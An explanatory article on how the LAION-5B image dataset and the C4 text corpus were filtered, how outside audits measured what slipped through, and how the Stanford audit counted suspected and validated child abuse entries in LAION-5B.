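# Independent audits of filtered web datasets: what was still in LAION-5B and C4

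## How web datasets are filtered and what an audit measures

LAION-5B and C4 are public datasets built from web pages for training AI models. LAION-5B lists about 5.85 billion images with their captions, and the German non-profit LAION released it in 2022. C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) holds the English text of about 365 million web pages, which Google researchers collected in 2019. Both have been used as a pretraining corpus, the large body of text or images from which a model first learns. Parts of LAION-5B were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and C4 was used to train Google's T5 and Meta's LLaMA language models.

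The makers of LAION-5B and C4 filtered both datasets before release, but outsiders later found some of the material that the filters targeted in each. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM, illegal to possess in most countries) in LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023). LAION (2024) accepted that its filters had missed links to illegal content. C4's makers had tried to remove every page containing an obscene word, but Washington Post reporters still spent days combing through slurs, obscenities and porn in the names of its source websites, as they recount in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound*.

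An independent audit is an examination of a dataset by people who did not build it. What the audit can establish depends on how the makers built the dataset, what they released and what the auditor counts.

### From crawl to release

Both datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. A recent snapshot covers around 3 billion pages, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced that dataset. Most of this is poor training material. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), the Google paper that introduced C4, describes most of the extracted text as gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and duplicates.

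Most of C4's filtering rules concern quality. Raffel and colleagues started with the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and kept only lines that ended in punctuation and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages not in English, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) and all but one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Only one rule dealt with offensive content, and it removed any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms.

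*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the main outside study of C4, shows that the word list removed a small share of the documents filtered out. The snapshot held about 1.1 billion English documents. Every filter except the word list left 395 million, and adding the word list left 365 million. Applied last, the word list removed about 30 million of the roughly 735 million documents removed in total, or 4%.

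LAION's volunteers searched the archived pages for images with alt-text, a short description for readers who cannot see the picture. They downloaded the images and removed very small files, very short captions and duplicates. Then they ran each image and its caption through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar items. They discarded pairs whose embeddings were too far apart, which removed around 90% of 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion. This step tests whether the caption fits the image, so an illegal image with an accurate caption can pass.

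LAION also filtered for safety, which meant deleting some items and only labeling others. It used the embeddings to find and delete illegal content. It mostly kept content that was offensive or sexual but legal, attaching tags and scores so that each user could decide what to leave out. The unsafe score, for example, is the probability LAION's own classifier gives that an image is sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. The classifier marked about 3% of the images as unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that "harmful images are likely to pass" and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

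C4 contains the text itself, so anyone with a copy can search it, whereas LAION-5B contains only links and captions, and anyone training on it has to download the images from the websites that host them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, which announced Thiel's findings, notes that such a dataset is hard to clean or recall because no central authority hosts the data. Auditing it is also harder, because links stop working and an auditor who downloads images from the remaining ones may end up possessing illegal material.

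Outsiders could examine LAION-5B and C4 only because their makers published them. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the training data of leading open models such as Llama 3 is not public, and that developers often treat their filtering methods as trade secrets. Most of what is publicly known about what remains after filtering therefore comes from open datasets.

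### Word lists, classifiers and fingerprints

Dataset makers use a few basic tools to remove unwanted content. One is a blocklist, a list of words that the filter checks for, dropping any page that contains one. The Washington Post (2023) counted 402 English terms and one emoji on C4's list. Some blocklists contain web addresses instead. For FineWeb, a text corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the first filter drops pages from a list of adult sites.

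A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score each item. The dataset's makers choose a threshold and remove items that score above it.

Hash matching computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each file and compares it with a hash list, a child-protection body's collection of hashes of known abuse images. An exact hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or re-saves the image.

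A blocklist ignores context, so it can remove a page of medical advice and keep a hateful page that avoids the listed words. A classifier also removes some acceptable material and keeps some harmful material. Hash matching rarely flags the wrong image, but it finds only images that somebody has already reported and catalogued.

Dataset makers can use several filtering tools in sequence. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a filter for biology text related to weapons. It keeps any document with fewer than two listed terms and can send the rest to a classifier. But according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most language-model pretraining uses simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity.

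### Counting what a filter misses

Four terms describe how well a filter works. To define them, suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 items, 1,000 of which are prohibited. A filter flags 4,750 items for removal, and 950 of those are prohibited.

- **Prevalence** is the share of the dataset that is prohibited: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- **Recall** is the share of all prohibited items that the filter catches: 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.
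- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are prohibited: 950 out of 4,750, or 20%.
- **Residual** is the prohibited material that remains after filtering: 50 items.

With N for the number of items before filtering, the residual follows from the other quantities:

residual = N × prevalence × (1 − recall)

Here that is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50. Fifty items may sound tolerable. But the residual grows in step with N, and web datasets are very large. Keeping the invented prevalence of 0.1% and changing only the size and the recall gives these figures:

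| Recall | Left in 1 million items | Left in 5.85 billion items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 585,000 |
| 95% | 50 | 292,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 58,500 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5,850 |

Even an accurate filter can leave many prohibited items in a dataset as large as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Suppose one pair in a thousand is prohibited and the filter misses one in a thousand of those. About 5,850 would remain. If prohibited pairs were a hundred times rarer, about 59 would remain, which is still unacceptable for abuse images.

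Detectors for harmful text miss many toxic pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 491 web pages, then tested several detectors on them. Their own detector, which gives the language model GPT-4 Omni detailed instructions, had a recall of 79% and a precision of 87% for toxic pages. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, had a recall of 51%. The researchers chose the pages to cover many sorts of harm, so these figures may not hold for a random sample of the web.

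Precision does not appear in the formula. Even if nearly everything the filter removed deserved removal, a large share of the prohibited items may have got through. Precision also depends on how rare prohibited items are. If the dataset held 100 of them instead of 1,000, the invented filter, with the same error rates, would catch 95 and still wrongly flag about 3,800 harmless items, so precision would drop from 20% to about 2.4%.

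*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier on a large web corpus and then checked its results. Of 975 documents in the classifier's most severe class, the check confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, source code and safety data sheets.

The maker of a filter can usually raise its recall by accepting lower precision. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used broad keyword rules to produce a corpus with almost no discussion of AI. The rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, much of it presumably harmless. That suited an experiment, but the paper says the method is probably unsuitable for production models.

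Filters also differ in whether they remove whole documents or individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models can learn from short stretches inside a document. A filter that works on whole documents then has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch those stretches. Recall measured over documents is therefore not comparable to recall measured over tokens.

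The makers of a dataset know N but usually know neither prevalence nor recall. Measuring either one requires a way to recognise prohibited items that is independent of the filter. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that a pool in its own training data with "0%" unsafe images has 0% only according to the labeller that built it. In one pool of 7.85 million admitted images, a majority verdict still classed 1.0% as unsafe, or about 78,500 images. In practice, researchers label samples and estimate prevalence and recall from those, which is difficult when the target is rare.

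### The questions an audit can answer

Audits of filtered datasets can measure how much targeted material remained, how much other material the filter wrongly removed, and what share of the targeted material it caught. In the invented example, these are 50 items, 3,800 items, and 950 out of 1,000. Each measure requires different evidence, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

To find out what remained, an auditor searches the released dataset with a tool other than the original filter. Thiel's audit of LAION-5B mainly took this approach, combining perceptual and exact hash matching with classifiers and a search for images whose embeddings were close to those of known cases. Outside bodies verified many of the new candidates, and the researchers did not view abuse images themselves. An auditor's tools also miss some items, so the number of confirmed finds is normally a minimum.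 If a search finds nothing, the dataset may be clean or the search may have been too weak.

Wrongly removed material is missing from the release, so an auditor needs the discarded data to find it. Dodge and colleagues had that data because they kept versions of C4 made with and without the word list. Their study is mainly about wrongful removal, and its best-known result is that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups. They recommend that anyone who documents a web dataset describe the excluded data as well as the included data and its sources.

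Recall, the share of the target material that a filter caught, is the hardest measure to establish because it requires both the released data and the data the filter removed. Suppose an auditor finds all 50 target items left in a dataset but has no access to what was removed. The filter may have caught 950 of 1,000 items, a recall of 95%, or 10 of 60, a recall of 17%. The released dataset would look much the same in either case. Confirmed abuse images make up well under one in a million entries in LAION-5B, but that low share is not evidence of a good filter, because such images may have been rare among the pages LAION started from. Neither Thiel's audit nor the study by Dodge and colleagues measures recall directly.

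Recall also matters most when a developer offers filtered data as a reason to trust a model. Before a model trains on a dataset, hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text that could help someone build weapons or cause mass harm. This can support an inability argument, a case that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give the idea some support, since their filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology for up to 10,000 further training steps. Developers of new models also report filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of its safety work, naming sexual content and personal data, and says that later filtering will target individual harms. But knowing that a developer ran a filter does not tell us how much hazardous text got through. An inability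 argument needs some estimate of what remains and some reason to think that a model could not learn the dangerous capability from it.

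## LAION's image filters and the first outside reviews

LAION designed its filters for an earlier, smaller dataset, LAION-400M, which lists 413 million images with English captions from web pages archived between 2014 and 2021. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), the announcement of 20 August 2021, describes the filtering in ten steps and is still the fullest public account of what LAION did about CSAM. When the Stanford findings came out more than two years later, LAION (2023) answered questions about LAION-5B by pointing to steps 6 to 9 of that announcement.

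### What LAION deleted and what it tagged

The first four steps were routine clean-up, such as deleting duplicates and dead links. The fifth used CLIP to check each caption against its image. LAION measured the match by cosine similarity, which rises towards 1 as two embeddings point in more similar directions. It deleted every pair below 0.3, a threshold it chose after people judged how well captions fitted their images at different values. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest.

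The other five steps dealt with sexual content. CLIP can compare an image with any written phrase, so LAION listed categories such as "selfie", "illustration" and "landscape", along with some sexual ones. It then found the two categories closest to each image. LAION tagged the image-text pair "NSFW" (not safe for work) if both categories were sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

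LAION looked for possible CSAM among the pairs tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE". It deleted those whose captions contained words related to children or teenagers. It also deleted any image whose two closest matching categories included one describing minors. This image check apparently also covered only pairs with those two tags, since the finished dataset still contained ordinary pictures of children. If so, pairs tagged "UNLIKELY" never went through either check. Finally, LAION repeated the procedure with words for animals.

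All other sexual content stayed in the dataset with its tag. LAION-5B followed the same policy with better labels. The unsafe score replaced the three tags, and a second classifier, Q16, marked images of violence and other disturbing subjects. Schuhmann and colleagues kept this material to encourage research on how to curate datasets.

| Material | LAION-400M (2021) | LAION-5B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
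| Image and caption do not match | Deleted | Deleted, with a looser threshold |
| Suspected CSAM | Deleted | Deleted |
| Legal sexual images | Kept, with one of three tags | Kept, with an unsafe score |
| Violent or degrading images | Kept, no tag | Kept, tagged by Q16 |
| Hateful captions | Kept, no tag | Kept, no tag |

Anyone who wanted a cleaner dataset had to remove the unwanted material themselves. When LAION's team used LAION-5B to retrain GLIDE, an image generator from OpenAI, they dropped pairs with an NSFW tag and captions containing words from a list of common slurs that they described as far from comprehensive.

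The LAION-5B paper describes how the team removed illegal content in only one sentence. The team kept no copy of the raw data, so nobody can now check what the filter removed, and its recall for CSAM is unknown.

### How LAION built the unsafe score

LAION gathered most of the labelled examples for training its classifier by searching LAION-400M for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to chosen keywords. It sorted them into five categories: neutral images, drawings and three kinds of sexual imagery. Some additions from art and illustration collections brought the total to about 682,000 images. The first classifier caught 96.45% of the sexual images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. LAION then switched to a small neural network that takes CLIP embeddings as its input. LAION reported that this network was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images, according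 to *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023).

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when unsafe images are rare. If 3% of images are unsafe, a classifier that flags nothing is right 97% of the time. None of the five categories concerned age. A high unsafe score meant an image looked sexual, but users could not tell from the score whether the image showed an adult or a child.

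### Why written concepts are a weak test for CSAM

CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it can recognise a concept only as well as captions on the web describe it. In Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel said that some of LAION's keywords made sense but others, such as "underaged", did not. People who post abuse images do not label them that way, and the word is a legal concept, "not something that a model is really trained on".

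Whether someone is underage depends on their date of birth and the law, and a picture shows neither. A model may learn what young children look like, but that helps less with teenagers. Even specialists cannot always tell, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which checked images for Thiel's audit, had a separate class for images in which the person's age was visually ambiguous.

The method also only ranks the categories on a list. If an image is close to a sexual category but closer to two harmless ones, it gets the tag "UNLIKELY". The result depends partly on which harmless categories LAION included.

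LAION looked at some of what its CSAM steps removed. Schuhmann reported that the procedure was "very conservative" and deleted many harmless pairs, and that this was acceptable because there were many more to collect. But inspecting deleted items measures only precision, and a filter that deletes many harmless pairs can still miss most of its targets.

LAION tested its NSFW tagger against a manual check of 3,456 image-text pairs, 12 of which were NSFW. The tagger caught 4 of the 12, a recall of 33%, and wrongly flagged 73 harmless pairs, which puts its precision at about 5%. With only 12 cases, the recall is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 61%), but even the top of that range is low for a safety filter.

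Schuhmann concluded that the NSFW rate, at under 1%, was low enough "to make this not an issue". Yet at a rate of 8 misses in 3,456 pairs, the whole of LAION-400M would contain about 960,000 misses. The CSAM checks started from the tags, so they could skip these pairs too. How the hand check treated "UNSURE" pairs is unclear, so some of the eight may still have gone on to the CSAM checks.

### The 2021 review of LAION-400M

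The first detailed outside review appeared within weeks of the release. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) began by entering ordinary words, including nationalities, family relations and simple adjectives, into LAION's public search page for the dataset. Many of the results were pornographic, and some showed rape. Words with even a slight connection to women tended to bring up such images.

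This showed that the material was in the dataset, but not how much of it there was. The search page ran on CLIP, so the fault might have been in how it ranked results. The researchers therefore downloaded the captions and links for all 413 million pairs and searched them directly. Of the pairs with "Desi" (a term for people of South Asian origin) in the caption, 34% also had one of seven sexual or suggestive words in the caption or the link. The share was 16% for "nun" and 28% for "Latina".

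They then looked at how LAION had tagged these roughly 25,000 suspicious pairs. About 59% were tagged "UNLIKELY" and only 5% "NSFW", which the researchers took as a sign that the tag was unreliable.

They acknowledged that the word search was crude. One of the seven words was "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel". If the search matched parts of words, some of the suspicious pairs were harmless and LAION had tagged them correctly. They chose the three words because those words had given bad results on the search page, so the percentages don't describe the dataset as a whole. LAION's hand check was small, but it is better evidence that the tagger missed a lot, because it did not start from words already known to give bad results.

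The review also found a problem in the caption-matching step. The researchers gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two descriptions. The accurate one, a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, scored 0.28, and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With LAION's threshold of 0.3, the filter would delete the accurate caption and keep the insulting one. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a conspiracy theory about his birthplace scored above the threshold and a factual description scored below it. The researchers made these examples up, so they show that a filter meant only to improve quality can favour offensive text, but not how often this happens on real pages.

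Birhane and colleagues warned about CSAM but did not count it. They asked what rate of abuse images anyone would accept in a dataset of a billion images, and pointed out that even a hypothetical rate of 0.1% would mean a million. They also reported innocent photographs of schoolgirls with captions full of terms that sexual predators search for. They expected companies' private datasets to have the same problems and called for independent auditors to have access to those datasets.

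The reviewers asked LAION to license the dataset for research only. They did not ask for its withdrawal, because withdrawn datasets tend to keep circulating and researchers lose the chance to study them. LAION responded in part. Schuhmann and colleagues credit such reviews with prompting the improved tagging in LAION-5B, and they advised against any use in commercial products. But they released it under the same permissive licence as before, which does not forbid commercial use.

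Google's developers also examined LAION-400M, which they had used to train the first version of their image generator Imagen. They found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), and Google never released that version.

### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

In a 2023 study, Birhane and colleagues asked whether the problem had grown with the dataset. They compared the captions, but not the images, in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. They drew 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They ran these through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism, which gives each text three probabilities, for hateful,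 targeted and aggressive speech.

Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions for which at least one of the three probabilities is above 0.5:

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The paper's headline increase of about 12% is cautious because it is measured from the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval to the bottom of the larger one's. The central estimates differ by about 15%.

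Applied to the full datasets, these rates give around 1.2 million flagged captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en. Most of the increase comes from the larger size of LAION-2B-en, which would have had about 6.9 million flagged captions even at LAION-400M's rate.

The difference in rates is too large to be due to chance, but the cause is uncertain. LAION lowered the caption-matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two releases, which the researchers give as one possible explanation. Another is that the larger crawl reached worse parts of Common Crawl. Comparing two datasets cannot separate these effects, so it does not show that larger datasets are generally more hateful.

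The absolute numbers depend on the classifier, and the researchers did not measure its error rate on captions. One of their examples, a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.902 for hatefulness, though not everyone would call it hate speech. The rates are so low that if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those errors would account for nearly a third of the captions it flagged in LAION-2B-en.

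The study also tested whether LAION's unsafe score for images helped identify hateful captions. About 6% of images above LAION's recommended cut-off had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those below it, which a careful user would keep. Unsafe images and hateful captions do overlap, but far more images fall below the cut-off than above it, so on these figures more than half of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. Some of the worst captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive images. A classifier that looks only at the image cannot catch those, and the researchers recommended filtering text and images together.

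### Why the warnings about CSAM stayed anecdotal

Researchers can legally download, count and quote hateful captions, but 404 Media reports that viewing, searching for or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a federal crime in the United States. A researcher who suspected that a link led to CSAM could not lawfully open it, and so could not check a classifier in the usual way, by looking at a sample of what it flagged.

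The Canadian Centre for Child Protection has special permission to view and verify images, and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain has an agreement with prosecutors that allows it to search for them. Two researchers at Purdue University work as deputised law enforcement officers in a secured facility. Most dataset researchers have no such arrangement.

Only isolated reports therefore reached the public. In August 2022, a user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, reported a LAION-5B entry that seemed to describe something related to paedophilia. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead but that they had removed it anyway because of the caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later found an entry with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics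 scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

Not finding CSAM was weak evidence that the dataset contained none, because reviewers could not lawfully use the methods most likely to find it. Thiel told Hendrix that people who worked with the data knew of the problem "to some degree," but only anecdotally. They had seen disturbing images or suspicious captions, but nobody had measured its extent. Champandard's tip prompted Thiel to look for a lawful way to measure it, and the resulting audit confirmed CSAM in LAION-5B in December 2023.

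### What LAION promised

LAION never claimed that its datasets were free of illegal material. In its 2021 announcement, LAION said that it could not guarantee this for Common Crawl and felt "obligated to try our best" to filter such content out. The same year, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher on Discord that LAION had tried to remove illegal material but could not guarantee that all of it was gone, 404 Media later reported. The LAION-5B paper warned users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe subset.

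An appendix to the same paper says more confidently that the safety tags filter out "almost all the unsafe results" on LAION's search page, and that this gives confidence that models trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. After the Stanford findings, LAION described its filters as "rigorous".

The published steps and warnings support LAION's account of a good-faith effort, but whether that effort was adequate is disputed. Thiel told 404 Media that it was good that LAION had tried, but that it did not appear to have consulted child safety experts. He told Hendrix that, with their help, LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset by checking files against hash lists. In the Hugging Face thread *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member replied to mattmdjaga that they believed LAION had filtered as much as possible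 and did not have access to all the hashes held by the main American child-protection body. By August 2024, when it released a cleaned version made with hash lists from two child-protection organisations, LAION had concluded that current filters alone could not reliably keep CSAM out of a dataset of this size.

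## The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began the audit in about September 2023, after an outsider brought the team some entries and said nobody else would act on them. The team already used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing tool, to screen all the social media posts it collected so that it would not accidentally store abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that none of the reported entries matched.

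A failure to match meant only that the images were not on PhotoDNA's list or that the links had stopped working. From this the team concluded that following up individual tips would not settle the question, so they designed a broader search. Thiel published the results on 20 December 2023.

### How the team searched without seeing the images

American law barred Thiel's team from viewing CSAM, so at each step they had to send the images to a machine or to people authorized to view them.

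The team used PhotoDNA as a remote service, so the images never passed through Stanford's computers. The team submitted a link, and Microsoft's system fetched the image, computed its hash, compared it with those of known abuse images and reported whether they matched.

Thiel recalled that the service had a default limit of about five queries a second. Checking all 5.85 billion links at that rate would take 37 years, so the team had to choose which ones to check. They tried using captions and LAION's own labels, and settled mainly on images with a high unsafe score. This narrowed the search, even though the score does not reflect age. Thiel called LAION's classifier "definitely helpful to this research". Without LAION's scores, the team would have needed to build its own classifier and run it on images it could not safely download.

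When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection through the centre's Project Arachnid. Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material* says the project combines automated detection with a team of analysts and sends removal notices to the companies hosting the images. The analysts sorted the matches by type of abuse, set aside those where they could not judge the person's age, and rejected any false alarms.

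Removing false alarms mattered because the team used the confirmed images to look for more. LAION-5B comes with a CLIP embedding for each image, which is a list of numbers representing its content. The team could take the embedding of a confirmed image and search for the entries with the most similar embeddings. This k-nearest-neighbours search, where k is the number of entries returned, finds images with a similar theme even if they look quite different. Thiel explained that if a photograph of a toaster had been wrongly confirmed, the search would have returned irrelevant images. The search used only the embeddings, so the team did not need to see the confirmed image or its matches.

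The neighbour search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team sent to PhotoDNA. The team ran the candidates that PhotoDNA did not flag through a classifier from Thorn, an American child safety organisation. The classifier estimates the probability that an image is CSAM, even if nobody has reported it before. This step required the images themselves, so the team set up a temporary cloud environment where the classifier could process them automatically. The team then sent the links with the highest probabilities to the Canadian analysts.

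Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the main American clearing house for reports of CSAM, gave the team access to its exact hashes of known images. LAION-5B's metadata already included exact hashes, which LAION had computed in early 2023 so that users could tell if someone had swapped the image behind a link. The team could therefore compare the two lists without downloading any images. Thiel thought this "not the most desirable way to do it", since exact hashes miss altered copies, but the comparison still found a number of known images among the billions of entries.

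| Check | Needs a working link | Can find images on no list |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Yes | No |
| Neighbour search | Not to search, but usually to check the results | Yes, as candidates |
| Thorn's classifier | Yes | Yes, as candidates |
| NCMEC's exact hashes | No | No |

The four checks partly compensate for one another's gaps. Exact hashes can identify an image whose link has died, PhotoDNA can identify one that a website has re-saved, and the classifier can identify one that is on no list. None of them could identify an image that was on no list and whose link had died.

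### From 27 matches to 3,226 suspected entries

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives counts from before and after the neighbour search for one segment of the dataset. The first pass produced 27 PhotoDNA matches. Searching for neighbours of each match turned up 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those 1,954.

The neighbour search raised the number of matches in that segment from 27 to 115. About one in 22 of the candidates that PhotoDNA could check was a known abuse image, whereas confirmed cases make up about one in six million entries in the whole dataset. PhotoDNA had no record of the other 1,866 candidates, but some may have been abuse images that nobody had catalogued, so the team also needed Thorn's classifier.

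The 88 matches included only 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times. The study's totals therefore count dataset entries rather than distinct images. Entries are the more relevant unit for training, because a model trains on a repeated image each time it appears.

In total, the team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. Both figures appear in 404 Media's opening paragraph and are the best ones to use, as long as the first is described as "suspected" and the second as "validated".

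The same 404 Media article also mentions "at least 2,000" suspected entries confirmed with third parties, and some news stories gave a total of 1,679. The most likely explanation is that reporters worked from different drafts. Stanford shared the study with journalists before publication, and its repository lists seven later revisions, six of them in the first week and the last in April 2024. The repository gives only the dates, so this is a guess. Revisions after publication cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because the conflicting figures were already in print on the first day.

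Headlines added to the confusion about the number. The Associated Press story *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images, but its headline omitted "suspected". Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) gave the validated number first and the possible thousands second. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts checked the images, has since described the result as "over a thousand" images.

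The other 2,218 suspected entries are harder to interpret, since nobody confirmed them or ruled them out. The centre confirmed matches only "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory, and its analysts cannot examine an image that has gone offline or confirm the age of someone whose age is unclear. A match with NCMEC's exact hashes is strong evidence even if the link no longer works, while a high classifier score is much weaker evidence. Without a breakdown of the 2,218 by method, the number of real cases among the entries that the team found could be anywhere from 1,008 to 3,226.

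According to LAION, the 1,008 validated links led to images classed as either "CSAM" or "likely CSAM", so some uncertainty remains even among these. LAION also tried to check Thiel's findings against its own records. In April 2024 Thiel supplied 3,114 exact hashes, and 1,714 entries in LAION-5B matched them. The remaining hashes were not necessarily mistakes. LAION had computed its hashes in early 2023, and an image's hash would have changed if a website had re-saved it before Stanford's tools reached it.

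Thiel also wrote that anyone holding a copy of LAION-5B with the images downloaded, even as late as 2023, would possess "thousands of illegal images". The 1,008 validated entries alone do not support "thousands", which is correct only if a good share of the suspected entries are real or the search missed many cases. Thiel made a weaker claim to 404 Media, that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it. The validated entries are enough to support that claim.

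### Why the count is a floor

Thiel called the result "inherently a significant undercount" because hash lists are incomplete, many links had died, the team could not access the images LAION originally downloaded, and classifiers of unsafe content make mistakes.

Dead links are the easiest of these to quantify. About 30% of the links that the team checked no longer worked, and in the segment described above the figure was the same. If a share d of the abuse links had died before the audit, and the team could find only the live ones, the original number would be:

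original number = number found / (1 − d)

If 30% of the links had died, the original number would be about 43% higher than the number found. Thiel gave Hendrix a range of 30 to 50% for the share of dead links. The share is probably higher for abuse images than for others, because child protection bodies work to get them taken down. If half of the abuse links had died, the original number would be double the number found. The exact hashes reduce this undercount a little, since they also covered links that had died after early 2023.

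Someone who downloaded LAION-5B in late 2023 would not have received images whose links were dead by then, but a company that downloaded it in 2022 may well have received them and may have trained a model on them. The count is therefore a better guide to what a new user would have received than to what the first models learned from, and Thiel had no way to measure the difference.

The team also examined only part of the dataset. It covered a little over 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or about 0.5% of LAION-5B. This is less than a fifth of the roughly 175 million images that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe. Thiel told Hendrix about sending hundreds of thousands of images to PhotoDNA, so the team probably checked most of the 32 million in a less intensive way, such as by using their stored hashes.

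The rate of CSAM in these 32 million entries cannot be extrapolated to the full dataset. The team chose them because they were more likely than others to contain CSAM, so the rate among them must be far above the average. The unexamined entries also contained some CSAM. In February 2024 Thiel sent LAION the hashes of 92 samples whose unsafe scores were lower than those of most of the detected images. A search limited to the highest-scoring images would have missed them.

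New images also take time to reach hash lists. Thiel pointed out that this delay helps explain why known abuse images were on large mainstream platforms. Many platforms check images only when users upload them, so an image posted before the platform introduced its check, or before the image was on a list, can stay up for years. Common Crawl collects old pages as well as new ones.

Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the problem "could be anywhere from two to five times" what the team had found. Thiel knew the data well, but this was a guess, and the study contains no calculation to support it. Thiel also did not say which count to multiply. The guess gives roughly 2,000 to 5,000 entries if applied to the validated count, and about 6,500 to 16,000 if applied to the suspected count. Thiel added that the true number was "not massively bigger" than the number detected and that much of the remaining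 material was ambiguous, such as intimate photographs of people whose age nobody could tell from the picture.

LAION rejects the larger estimates. It later removed 2,236 links using hash lists and called this an upper bound, though only for images already known to the organisations that supplied the lists. Thiel's guess also includes images that no organisation had listed.

### What the study inferred about trained models

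Before the audit, researchers generally assumed that image generators could produce sexual images of children by combining what they had learned from adult pornography with what they had learned from ordinary photographs of children. Thiel's findings raised the possibility that some models had also learned from photographs of real abuse.

Thiel wrote that the amount of CSAM in the dataset did not necessarily mean that it drastically changed what a model could produce, beyond what the model could already produce by combining concepts, but that it "likely does still exert influence". Thiel was more worried about repeated images, because a model trained on the same picture many times is more likely to produce something resembling it. An image that appears eight times could lead a model to reproduce the likeness of a particular victim.

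The study did not test how the abuse images affected models trained on them. That would have required training one model with the images and another without them, then comparing their outputs. Doing this openly with real CSAM would be illegal. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) later used a harmless stand-in to avoid this problem in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Thiel's evidence concerns what was in the dataset, and any conclusion from it about a model's behaviour is an inference from how such models generally learn.

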